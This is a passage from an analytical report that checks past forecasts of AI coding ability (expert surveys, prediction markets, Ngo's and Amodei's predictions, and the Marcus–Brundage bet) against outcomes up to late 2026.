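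The gotree rebuild gives a rough idea of the speedup for larger programs. If a human engineer works 40 hours a week, Epoch AI's estimate implies that the agent was between 6 and 49 times as fast. But the people who wrote the original program had already done the part that Brooks considered hardest.

Much of what he wrote about that part still describes where AI projects go wrong. He thought syntax errors were trivial compared with conceptual ones, and MenuGen's bug with email addresses was conceptual. He also expected trouble from the arbitrary rules of other people's institutions, and most of the human interventions in the App Store trial involved Apple's rules and security prompts.

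### The cocktail-party version

In 1988 Rich and Waters set out to debunk what they called the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming. An Aalto University course page, *Automated Software Engineering*, reproduces the description: an end user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement, and a fully automatic system turns it into an efficient program, in any domain. This matches level 5 except that it leaves out deployment and upkeep. Rich and Waters gave no date by which it would or wouldn't happen, but their 1992 paper called such expectations "probably unachievable".

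They argued that nobody can describe a program briefly to a listener who doesn't know the subject. A system that served everyone would therefore have to be an expert in every field, and they saw no sign that AI was close to that. They were right about the need for knowledge and about the state of AI in 1992, but they didn't foresee that a single model could learn something about accounting, music lessons and tax from an enormous body of text. They came close with their view, quoted in UT Austin's course notes, that the benefits of automatic programming come almost entirely from reusing knowledge, since language models reuse a great deal of other people's code.

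Language models have also revived an idea that Rich and Waters had dismissed. Researchers in the 1970s tried to generate programs from examples of input and output, but the method didn't scale beyond toy programs, and by 1992 it seemed to be "of only theoretical interest." The agent that rebuilt gotree did something similar on a far larger scale, although it could generate as many examples as it needed.

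Their argument about requirements has held up much better. In their example of a cash machine, it is easy to say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount. A complete requirement would also have to cover the layout of every screen, fraud by the bank's own staff, tampering with cards and every way the phone line could fail. They argued that no requirement is ever complete, so the system has to make reasonable assumptions and explain them so that the user can correct the bad ones. The rules of VISTA require an agent to fill the gaps silently, so it makes the assumptions but doesn't explain them.

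Rich and Waters expected future systems to be more like vacuum cleaners, which save a lot of work but still need somebody to push them, than like self-cleaning ovens, which need only the press of a button. Aalto University's page, written after language models had begun to fix real bugs, still calls fully automated programming a myth. That is out of date for small web applications such as a habit tracker, which AI can now sometimes build from a prompt with every feature working. But nobody has yet shown that it is wrong about software that has to keep up with its users' changing needs over several years.

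## How accurate were surveys of AI researchers?

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 got the overall pace of progress about right, though they expected AI to write simple code about five years later than it did. Those who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse, predicting that AI was years away from doing several things it could already do. Only one forecast in these surveys was about a complete application: researchers in 2023 expected AI to be able to build a payment site by 2028. AI has probably reached that milestone early, but nobody has shown that the sites it builds are secure.

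### Who answered

The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of the first round.

| Survey | Whom the team asked | Answers | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May and June 2016 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
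| October 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team offered participants $50 after a pilot study showed that payment brought in more responses. The team ran a fourth survey in 2024. In its October 2025 *FAQ*, AI Impacts said the results of that survey were coming soon and advised readers to treat all the forecasts as rough estimates.

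The invitations did not mention risk, so people with strong views on it had little reason to respond more often than others. However, Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not respond in 2023, and found that people working in industry were 61% as common among those who responded. This could matter for questions about what the best-resourced laboratories can do, since people in industry are more likely to know.

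All three surveys asked when particular tasks would become feasible, meaning that a top laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to. The 2016 survey included 32 tasks and the 2023 survey included 39. Each person saw only a few, so a task in the 2023 survey received around 250 answers. In 2016, only 36 people answered the question about writing Python code.

### From three answers to one date

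Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma curve, to each person's three answers. Two numbers define it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis.

They then averaged the curves. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the probabilities that *n* people give to the task being feasible within *t* years, the combined forecast is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

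and the survey's median date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. This can be a date that nobody believes in. If half the respondents are 90% sure of a task by 2026 and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50%, although none of them thinks it is a toss-up.

The Python question shows how much the method affects the forecast. Among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 10 years, or 2026. The combined curve, which also includes people who gave probabilities, reaches 50% after 8.2 years, in 2024.

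A gamma curve is defined by two numbers, so it usually can't match a respondent's three answers exactly. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) gives the example of a respondent who thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. When he used more flexible curves that match every answer, the combined forecast hardly changed. Taking the median of the curves instead of their average made a bigger difference, but he was very unsure which of the two is better.

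### Two ways of asking for the same date

Researchers give later dates when asked how likely something is by a certain year than when asked in what year it will reach a certain probability. This difference appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. In the 2023 survey, people who named years typically gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 20 years. Those who named probabilities typically gave a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40.

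The effect is less consistent for specific tasks. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared the two formats on ten tasks from the 2016 survey. Asking for a probability led to a later forecast on five tasks, the same forecast on three and an earlier one on two. For writing a top-forty song, one of the five, people who named years gave a 50% chance within ten years, while those who named probabilities gave 27.5%.

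Scott Alexander suggests in his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* that most respondents had never thought about these questions so precisely and made up answers on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects. That seems likely, since many of them work on narrow problems such as computer vision and have no reason to forecast when AI will fold laundry.

The probability format also suited coding tasks poorly because the earliest date it offered was ten years away. Someone who expected AI to do a task in six months and someone who expected it in six years might both answer "95% within ten years", and the fitted curve would not show the difference. The half of respondents who got this format therefore gave little information about the years in which AI learned to program.

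Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and give the two equal weight.

### Simple Python code

The Python task is at level 1. The AI system has to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. It receives only a specification of what a sorted list is and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. In 2016 the median answers were 3 years for a 10% chance (2019), 10 years for 50% (2026) and 20 years for 90% (2036).

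Alexander dates the achievement to 2021, the year of OpenAI's Codex. If he is right, the task took about half as long as the median respondent expected. That is still a fairly good forecast, because 2021 is well inside the range between the 10% and 90% dates.

The 2022 panel's error is harder to excuse because Codex had come out a year earlier. The panel's median answer was 2025, so the typical respondent still thought AI was three years away from writing simple Python code.

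The date of 2021 assumes that "given" in the survey question means what the system receives when it does the task, regardless of what it learned in training. Rethink Priorities read it this way when it scored the survey. One could object that Codex had much more than a specification and some examples, since it had learned from a huge amount of public code, including many versions of quicksort. But Rethink Priorities' reading seems better, because the survey's StarCraft question gives the AI only a video of the screen, and nobody takes that to rule out other training data.

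Under the stricter reading, AI would have to write an algorithm it had never seen, and the milestone would fall later than 2021. The survey also set no success rate. Codex failed on most HumanEval problems at the first attempt, so a respondent who took the milestone to mean reliable code could reasonably say in 2022 that AI hadn't reached it.

### Scoring all 32 tasks

Levermore (2023) scored every task in the 2016 survey for Rethink Priorities in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a laboratory could do the work within a year, so he used the probabilities that respondents had given for five and a half years. He included only respondents who had named years, because the others had given no probability for any date before 2026.

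He judged that AI had publicly done 10 of the 32 tasks. The panel's probabilities implied about 9, so it estimated the overall pace very well. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.21. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Rethink Priorities also calculated that the score would have been 0.26 if the panel had forecast every waiting time to be 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if it had forecast every task to arrive 1.5 times sooner.

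These scores involve some rounding. The panel gave the Python task a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10, and Levermore used 10% for the scoring date, which fell between the two. AI had done the task by then, so the panel's penalty was (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. A straight line between the two points gives 24% and a penalty of 0.57.

Levermore thought the rounding was unfair to the panel, but it helped the panel's score about as much as it hurt. For example, the panel gave AI a 50% chance of matching human telephone bankers within six years. He also rounded this down to 10%, which improved the panel's score when AI failed to do it. Using straight lines for all 32 tasks gives a score of 0.22, almost the same as his. But the panel's lead shrinks, because the later dates now score 0.23 and the sooner ones 0.25.

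The panel's views about which tasks would come first also did little to improve its score. On the straight-line method, its average probability was 37% for the tasks that AI had done and 25% for the others, so it knew something about the order. But a forecaster who gave every task the panel's overall average of 29% would have scored 0.22, the same as the panel. The panel lost as much by being confident about the wrong tasks, such as the video game Angry Birds, as it gained from the right ones.

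Rethink Priorities reached a slightly more favourable conclusion by shuffling the predicted dates among the tasks, which produced a score of 0.31. But it used only one shuffle, which scored worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles.

### How much depends on the verdicts

With only 32 tasks, one disputed verdict can noticeably change the average score. For a task forecast at 10%, changing the verdict from "not done" to "done" raises the penalty from 0.01 to 0.81 and the average by 0.025. That is half the gap between the panel's published score and the score for the later dates.

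Several verdicts were disputed:

- **StarCraft.** DeepMind's AlphaStar beat many professionals, but it did not work from a video of the screen and could not beat the very best players more than half the time. Levermore first counted the task as done, then changed his mind.
- **Explaining moves in computer games.** He went the other way here, after trying ChatGPT on Scrabble and asking it to comment on an imagined video game. Together these two changes moved the panel's score from 0.19 to 0.21.
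- **Sorting very long lists.** One reviewer felt strongly that language models shouldn't count, but accepted the verdict of "done" because it was based on a different kind of system.
- **A good high-school history essay.** Levermore said no. A reader then pointed to an essay by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and he agreed that it was good enough but left the verdict alone because the chatbot had come out too late. Counting it would raise the score to 0.24.

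Levermore's own 90% range for the number of tasks done was 7 to 15.

A more systematic problem is that the survey asked what a laboratory *could* do, but Levermore could only check what laboratories had publicly done. The panel was 90% confident that AI would be able to beat the best humans at Angry Birds by 2022. This forecast counted as a miss, although he thought the main reason was that no laboratory had seriously tried. He guessed that the top laboratories would have had a 40% to 50% chance of managing two of four missed tasks (Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Go from fewer games and learning Atari games in 20 minutes) if they had spent the previous year on them.

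The ten-year dates from the 2016 survey arrived in the middle of 2026, when many more of the forecasts could be checked. Nobody seems to have published a new scoring of the full list. The panel gave the Python task a 50% chance by 2026 and AI had done it, so the Brier score is (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. A forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% would get the same score. The score doesn't depend on how early AI wrote the code, so it would have been identical if AI had first written quicksort in the spring of 2026.

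### What went wrong in 2022

Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys. By his count, six tasks in the 2016 survey came earlier than the median predicted date and six came later, which suggests no bias in either direction. In the 2022 survey, nine came early and none came late. The panel had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did.

Alexander's "none late" result for the 2022 survey means very little. He was writing in June 2023, and the survey's earliest median date was 2024, so no forecast could have been late yet. His count for the 2016 survey has a milder version of the same problem, because in 2023 a task expected in 2026 could count as early but not as late.

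The nine early tasks are much stronger evidence. AI had done three of them before the survey began. Besides writing the Python code, it had learned to sort unfamiliar images into groups in 2021, and a program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019. The panel expected AI to do the image task in 2025 and the poker task in 2027.

Respondents may have assumed that milestones AI had already met, such as "win at poker", referred to something harder. That would not explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which Alexander points out were met by ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed. No AI had done those tasks when the panel answered, and the median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years.

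The verdicts on ChatGPT may have been generous. It often made things up in 2022, so it may not have answered factual questions "better than an expert." Stricter grading would move some of these dates later, though it would not explain the poker forecast. It would also make the 2016 panel look less accurate, because several of its successes depend on the same verdicts.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten for a problem of medium difficulty, whatever the current year is. This worked in 2016 because many of the medium problems were five or ten years away, but by 2022 some were only months away. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to master tasks and the actual order. If he is right, the 2016 panel's good score was partly luck.

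### A payment site from scratch

The 2023 survey added seven tasks. In one, an AI system gets "a set of specifications" and, "without more input from humans", has to "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing". The site needs a frontend (the pages a customer sees), a backend (the program and database behind them) and "secure payment integration".

This is level 3, because the site doesn't need real customers. Somebody has already written the specifications, so that part is easier than in the music teacher's request. The site also has to be secure, which adds a difficulty that most tests of level 3 don't have.

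Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave the task at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. The same respondents thought it would take longer before AI could find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project.

AI can now do most of what the question describes. The best score on Vibe Code Bench, which includes some applications that take test payments, rose from about 62% to 94% during 2026. The survey's task is also easier than the benchmark in one way, because a laboratory could spend up to a year preparing its system for it. AI could therefore very probably build a site that works in normal use by the end of 2026, and perhaps by the start of that year. For that part of the task, the survey's forecast of 2028 was one to two years too late.

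Nobody has shown that AI meets the demand for security. Vibe Code Bench doesn't measure it, and the mistakes that matter most in payments may cause no visible error. *Reading the signals*, from the payments company Stripe, describes some of these mistakes in AI-built sites. In one case, the customer's browser creates the order only after the bank has set the money aside. If the customer closes the tab in between, the money is held but there is no order. On the music teacher's site, a parent could have money tied up for a lesson that doesn't appear in the calendar, and the error log would be empty.

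In another of Stripe's examples, the site treats slow payment methods like cards and delivers the product as soon as the customer returns from the payment page, although the money may arrive a day or more later. A test that pays with a card and checks for a confirmation would not catch this mistake. Such examples don't show how often agents make these mistakes, or whether human programmers make fewer.

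The condition about human input is also uncertain. The benchmark's agents receive working keys, but to take real money, somebody has to open an account with a payment company and prove their identity. This is not an obstacle if the specifications can include a ready-made account, but if the AI has to obtain one itself, success may depend more on the payment company's rules than on the AI.

I would call the forecast too late, with moderate confidence.

 

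The panel's forecast was too late if a security team would find payment sites built by current agents about as safe as ordinary commercial ones. If such sites keep failing until 2028, the panel was right.

### Newer panels

More recent surveys of experts have also been too cautious about coding. LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks that is closest to level 1. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, reaching the 2030 figure years early. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

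METR's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours in spring 2026, when the panel forecast what it would be at the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 3.5 hours, and the general public said 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the time horizon has almost certainly passed all three forecasts.

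## How did predictions and bets about whole applications turn out?

Richard Ngo predicted in 2023 that AI would design, code and distribute whole applications by the end of 2025. He was very nearly right, as an AI agent did all three for a simple iPhone application a few months after his deadline. Prediction markets on similar claims are harder to judge because their creators added conditions about popularity, success rates or human help that changed what people were betting on. Gary Marcus's challenges over bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines don't come due until 2027 and 2029.

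### Whole apps by the end of 2025

Ngo (2023), who worked at OpenAI at the time, made ten predictions for the end of 2025 in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* and gave them a probability above 50%. One was that neural networks would "autonomously design, code and distribute whole apps (but not the most complex ones)". The word "distribute" puts this prediction at level 4. It doesn't reach level 5 because it excludes the most complex applications and doesn't mention upkeep.

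His own guess was closer to two years, or spring 2025, but he allowed 2.75 years because he expected other people to judge the results by different standards.

Ngo based the predictions on a framework that compares AI with human experts who have limited time. A "one-hour AGI" (artificial general intelligence), for example, beats most experts at most mental tasks when the experts get an hour. Ngo listed developing a new app as a one-day task and writing a new operating system as a one-month task. He thought AI in 2023 had reached the one-second level, was close to one minute, and was a couple of years away from one hour. So he expected AI to build apps before it could do one-day tasks in general.

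A commenter objected that coding assistants succeed because most programming resembles something already on the internet, and that language models will never write an unusual program that takes a person weeks to work out. Even if this is true, Ngo could be right about apps, because booking sites and habit trackers are among the most familiar programs.

The App Store trial of April 2026, in which the agent needed a little human help, came about four months after the deadline. AI may have been capable of this by December 2025 without anyone testing it, although GPT-5, released that August, scored only 20% on Vibe Code Bench. Ngo's date was therefore slightly early if "whole apps" means one simple app, and further off if it means most of the apps people ask for. His private guess of spring 2025 was about a year early.

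Another of his predictions did worse because it covered every case. He expected AI to beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. In Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, the creator invited people to submit counterexamples and ruled "no" in January 2026. One trader had pointed out that AI completed about half of a set of 4-to-15-minute tasks in 2024, but that this was an average and the question depended on the worst case.

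### Adding 100,000 users

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions. The price serves as the crowd's probability, and the person who wrote the question usually decides the outcome. One user turned Ngo's sentence about apps into a market, *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps*, with detailed terms.

The AI had to write at least 99% of the code. People could ask for changes in ordinary language, do up to 10% of the other work (such as deployment), and do anything the AI wasn't permitted to do, such as setting up legal ownership. The application also needed 100,000 users, 10,000 users paying $1 each, or 1,000 users paying $10 each. An application that went viral only because an AI had made it would not count.

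These terms allow more human help than Ngo's word "autonomously" does, but they also require the app to be popular, and Ngo had said nothing about how many people would use it. A trader had suggested the popularity condition to rule out toys, reasoning that if AI could build serious apps, some would reach that scale many times over. That doesn't follow, because a perfect booking site for one music teacher might have 40 users. Companies that can reach 100,000 people also tend to employ programmers, who in 2025 would probably have written more than 1% of the code.

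The condition also made the deadline for building the app earlier. If an app takes six months to gain its users, the AI has to build it by the middle of 2025.

Traders gave the market 36% in December 2024 and 29% in November 2025, according to Manifold. The 29% doesn't necessarily conflict with Ngo's estimate of more than 50% for his original claim. A trader could give that claim 60%, think a capable AI would then have an even chance of producing a popular app in time, and so give the market 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The market's probability may have fallen, even as AI got much better at programming, because less time remained before the deadline.

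It is unclear how the creator finally ruled. Under the written terms, the answer is probably "no", because no well-documented application appears to have met all of them by the deadline. A "no" would be only weak evidence about whether AI could build and distribute an app.

A trader raised the same problem in Manifold's *AI will commonly be used to code simple apps*, a market about ordinary people typing a description of an app, such as one for calendar booking, and getting one that works. The trader asked whether the market was about AI being able to do this or about many people using it. Most simple apps already exist, so people may find it easier to search for one than to have AI build another.

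### A website from one prompt

The Manifold market *Will an AI be able to create a website via text prompt* had a deadline of the end of 2024, and its terms became stricter over time. At first, an AI given a detailed request and about $100 had to produce a reasonably good-looking website. It could use any tools, including commercial site builders.

In March 2023 the creator added that the tool must be generally available and its designs should be about as good as a particular company's site. From April the user could provide only the text prompt, so the AI also had to arrange hosting and buy a domain name if the site needed one. By July 2024 the AI had to succeed on 80% to 90% of reasonable prompts, a condition the creator took from ChatGPT's draft answer to a trader's question.

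This is a simple version of level 4. Strangers must be able to open the site, but it can be mostly static, with no accounts or payments. The creator was also willing to accept an address under the domain of the company that builds the site, which would remove a step that took Karpathy time when he made MenuGen.

One trader argued in 2023 that a tool from Framer, a website-design company, already met the terms, and sold their shares at a loss so that they could argue without a stake. Another noticed that the demonstration site had only one page and that text that looked like links led nowhere. The market's creator sided with the critics because Framer's designs weren't good enough, a person had to connect the links, and the tool couldn't take ideas from other websites.

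Near the end, another trader complained that this was a "default no" market. He or she said people thought they were betting on whether some prompt would produce a website, when they were really betting on whether the creator would be forced to admit that the AI worked for all reasonable prompts. Someone else replied that the price had been fairly high for a long time, so traders had seen the outcome as open. Both points are fair, since traders can allow for a strict judge in ways that someone who sees only the title and the price can't.

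The probability on Manifold was 17% in mid-December 2024 and later 14%. The final ruling is again unclear, but "no" seems right under the strict terms. AI probably met those terms in 2025 or early 2026, about a year late, though this is a rough estimate because nobody seems to have measured the success rate on this kind of site. If one page with a few dead links is enough, Framer did this more than a year early.

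A related Manifold market, *Will AI be able to generate an interactive web front-end*, had no suitable test to settle it. By the end of 2024, AI had to be able to write the part of an application that users see, at least 2,000 lines long, with 80% success on any such task that a senior engineer could do. The market price was 10% that December. In January the creator resolved it at 25%, arguing that AI was on the edge of this ability and that nobody had made a benchmark for it.

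Traders objected that the question was whether AI had succeeded, not whether it was close. Some of them also lost money on the ruling. Someone who bought "no" at 90 got back 75, a 17% loss, while someone who bought "yes" at 10 made a 150% profit, even though nobody had shown that the event had happened.

Vibe Code Bench now provides much of the missing evidence. It tests whole applications, which is harder, but GPT-5 scored only 20% eight months after the deadline, so AI very probably did not reach an 80% success rate in 2024. The best score passed 80% during 2026, which makes AI between one and two years late for this market. That estimate understates the delay, because the score counts tests passed and the market required whole tasks to succeed.

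### Two thousand lines

Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* required "a sophisticated 2000 line program". The title describes level 2, but the terms are closer to a small level 3 application. The program needed several user interfaces, a database and several processes running at once. It also had to combine the output of multiple advanced AI models, at least one of them less than 30 days old.

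That last requirement also tests whether the programming AI can find and read instructions that can't be in its training data, because the model they describe is new. The AI could make any number of attempts, but it had to pick out the successful program itself, and nobody could refine the prompt by trial and error first.

In spring 2025 the creator, Logan Zoellner, reported that the best model could consistently write about 250 lines before making basic errors. He remembered GPT-4 writing about 50 lines when it came out in March 2023. He concluded that AI was about three doublings short of 2,000 lines.

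He didn't give a date, but his figures imply one. Going from 50 lines to 250 in about two years is 2.3 doublings, or one every 10 or 11 months. Three more doublings would take until about the end of 2027, but Cursor's million-line browser appeared in January 2026.

The extrapolation failed mainly because Zoellner was measuring how much code a model could write from a single prompt, whereas agents write a program in pieces, run it and fix what breaks. Another trader had already mentioned getting projects of about 1,000 lines from an agent in one go. Cotra similarly points out that large software projects split into parts, such as a checkout page and an inventory panel, that different people can build at the same time. The total length of a program is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to write.

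The probability on Manifold was 53% in April 2025 and 57% in September, but had dropped to 12% by 6 December. How Zoellner ruled is unclear. AI could probably write an ordinary 2,000-line program by the deadline, but it may not have met all the extra terms until early 2026.

In *When will a free and public AI be able to write*, LordNPython (2023) asked users of Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities without betting, when such an AI would write working programs of at least 50,000 lines. The combined forecast of 38 people was July 2026. Metaculus annulled the question in June 2024, so it has no official result. Cursor's browser met the length requirement about half a year before the forecast date, but it worked only on simple websites, and Cursor's agents were not a free tool.

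### An application that AI looks after for a year

Only one of these markets covers upkeep. Manifold's *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself* requires an AI to build a web application of at least 2,000 lines, then run it for a year with at least 100 active users. During that year, the AI must fix 20 bugs and add four features. Somebody must also publish all the prompts so that others can repeat the work.

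This is level 4 with a year of maintenance.

The number of bugs is an odd requirement, since an application with only ten bugs could never qualify. The year of operation also delays any "yes", so an AI that became capable of all this in June 2026 could not prove it before June 2027.

In May 2026 the market's probabilities were 4% for 2025, 6% for 2026, 12% for each of six later periods and 19% for after 2054. The median date is therefore between 2034 and 2038, but I would ignore it.

 

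The market had only four traders, and they still gave a 4% chance to a year that had already ended. A question listed beside it, about AI building and operating a platform with at least 1,000 active users, had a forecast of August 2030. That was several years earlier than the market's forecast, even though it required ten times as many users. No published record shows an AI doing a full year of such work, so the question is still open.

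### Ten thousand lines without a bug

In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, offered to bet against him. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes five tests, of which AI would have to pass three. One is to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries would not count.

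Marcus put up $100,000, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000. Musk never replied, so there was no bet.

The length puts this test at level 2, but "reliably" and "bug-free" make it far harder than most level 2 predictions. If every line has the same chance of containing a bug, independently, a 90% chance of 10,000 clean lines requires no more than about one bug per 95,000 lines. Testing also can't prove that a program has no bugs. A program that passes 2,000 tests chosen at random from everything its users might do could still fail as often as about once in 670 uses (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

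Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* uses a human programmer's code as its standard, because the market's creator considered "bug-free" silly and untestable. The AI's code may have as many bugs as a human programmer's version and may use libraries about as much as people normally do. The AI can also meet the standard even if it fails at specialised work, such as highly secure code or an efficient compiler. The creator, not Marcus, will judge the outcome.

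This market stood at 80% in July 2025. Metaculus forecasters were more confident about a question that kept "bug-free" in its title. In October 2024 they gave it a 90% chance of happening before 2030, and by September 2025 they had raised that to 95%. The market's looser condition should be at least as likely to be met as the stricter one, so either the two groups disagreed about AI or the Metaculus forecasters also didn't take "bug-free" literally.

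AI has not clearly met either version. The gotree copy was long enough and failed only one test, but the agent had a working program to imitate instead of a non-expert's description. The requirement to work "reliably" is also hard to meet. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt expected that by the end of the year AI would have even odds of completing some easily checked software jobs that would take a person years. He expected 90% reliability only on jobs that would take a person hours or days.

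### Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, including writing the 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

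A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, which the two men suggest could mean $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count as feasible even if nobody has done it. The judges have broad discretion, so the outcome may depend heavily on how literally they take "bug-free".

Brundage breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss. If *p* is his chance of winning,

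p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

which gives *p* = 20/22, or about 91%. Both men have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the bet really decides who chooses the charity. The 91% still holds if each would have given the same amount to his own choice anyway.

The ten tasks vary widely in difficulty. Three of them are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI must complete at least one of these three, and at least two if it fails the coding task. If all ten tasks were independent and equally likely to be completed, each would need about an 89% chance of success to give Brundage a 91% chance of winning.

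The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes. He comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above 9%, so he would accept the bet whether he thought that chance was 10% or 99%. In a note added to their announcement, he and Brundage said the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, he loses about $16,300 on average. Metaculus forecasters were not generally sceptical of AI, though. On a related question, they gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, which suggests that Musk would have been the favourite in the bet he ignored.

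The 17% figure is nearly two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. For example, one of the ten tasks is to translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. By mid-2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI agents had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions in mathematics.

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this correct, though she thought AI could perhaps pass the reading test. She recorded Brundage's view from 2025 that, "very roughly", AI would be clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027.

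Marcus has not changed his mind. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which would include level 5. Marcus (2026) replied in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk had made a similar prediction for 2025 and had moved the date. Marcus had offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time, and Musk had not answered. In December, Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reported Marcus as saying that AGI would not arrive in 2027. He and Brundage had agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of AGI's generality, so he presumably still expects to win their bet.

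### Verdicts in December 2026

In the last column, "late" means that AI reached the milestone after the due date. A market with a low price was not wrong in these cases, because its traders expected AI to miss the date.

| Prediction | Level | Due date | Verdict | Years early or late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ngo: AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps | 4 | End of 2025 | Narrow miss, judged by one simple app | About 0.3 late, or less |
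| Manifold: the same, with 100,000 users or equivalent sales (29%) | 4, plus popularity | End of 2025 | Probably no | Unknown |
| Manifold: a hosted website from one prompt (14%) | 4, for a very simple site | End of 2024 | Probably no under the final terms | Roughly 1 late |
| Manifold: an interactive web front-end (10%) | Part of 3 | End of 2024 | Resolved at 25%, though "no" fits better | 1 to 2 late |
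| Manifold: a sophisticated 2,000-line program (12%) | 2 to 3 | End of 2025 | Probably yes by its title, doubtful under its full terms | On time, or slightly late |
| LordNPython: a working 50,000-line program from a free AI | 2 | July 2026 (combined forecast) | Annulled | About 0.5 early on length alone |
| Manifold: an application that AI maintains for a year | 4, plus upkeep | No single date | Not shown | Open |
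| Brundage: 8 of 10 tasks, including 10,000 bug-free lines | 2, for the code | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
| Marcus: AI won't pass 3 of 5 tests, including the same code test | 2, for the code | 2029 | Not yet due | Open |
| Manifold: 10,000 "reasonably" bug-free lines (80%) | 2 | End of 2029 | Not yet due | Open |

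## How did dates for the end of hand-written code turn out?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September. He was probably less than a year too early for Anthropic itself. In the wider industry, by most measures, AI still wrote only about half of the code in autumn 2026. A prediction that AI would replace most programmers by spring 2026 was wrong. Some low opinions of coding agents were also outdated within months.

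A prediction of when AI will write a given share of code doesn't correspond to any of the five levels. A programmer could split a complete application (level 3) into hundreds of functions, have AI write each one (level 1) and fit them together by hand. AI would then have written nearly all the code, even if it couldn't build the application on its own.

### What Amodei said

Amodei made the prediction on 10 March 2025, in a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The deadline was 10 September 2025 for the first claim and 10 March 2026 for the second. The second claim is much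 weaker, because "may" could mean a 30% chance.

He didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the prediction as "90% of all the code produced", which is broader than what he said. He introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. But he was answering a question about AI's effect on jobs generally, so software in general is the more natural reading.

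Amodei also expected programmers to keep deciding what the application should be, how to design it and whether the design was secure. On the music teacher's booking site, for example, a person would still decide which families can see which lessons. He thought AI would "eventually" take over these decisions too, but gave no date.

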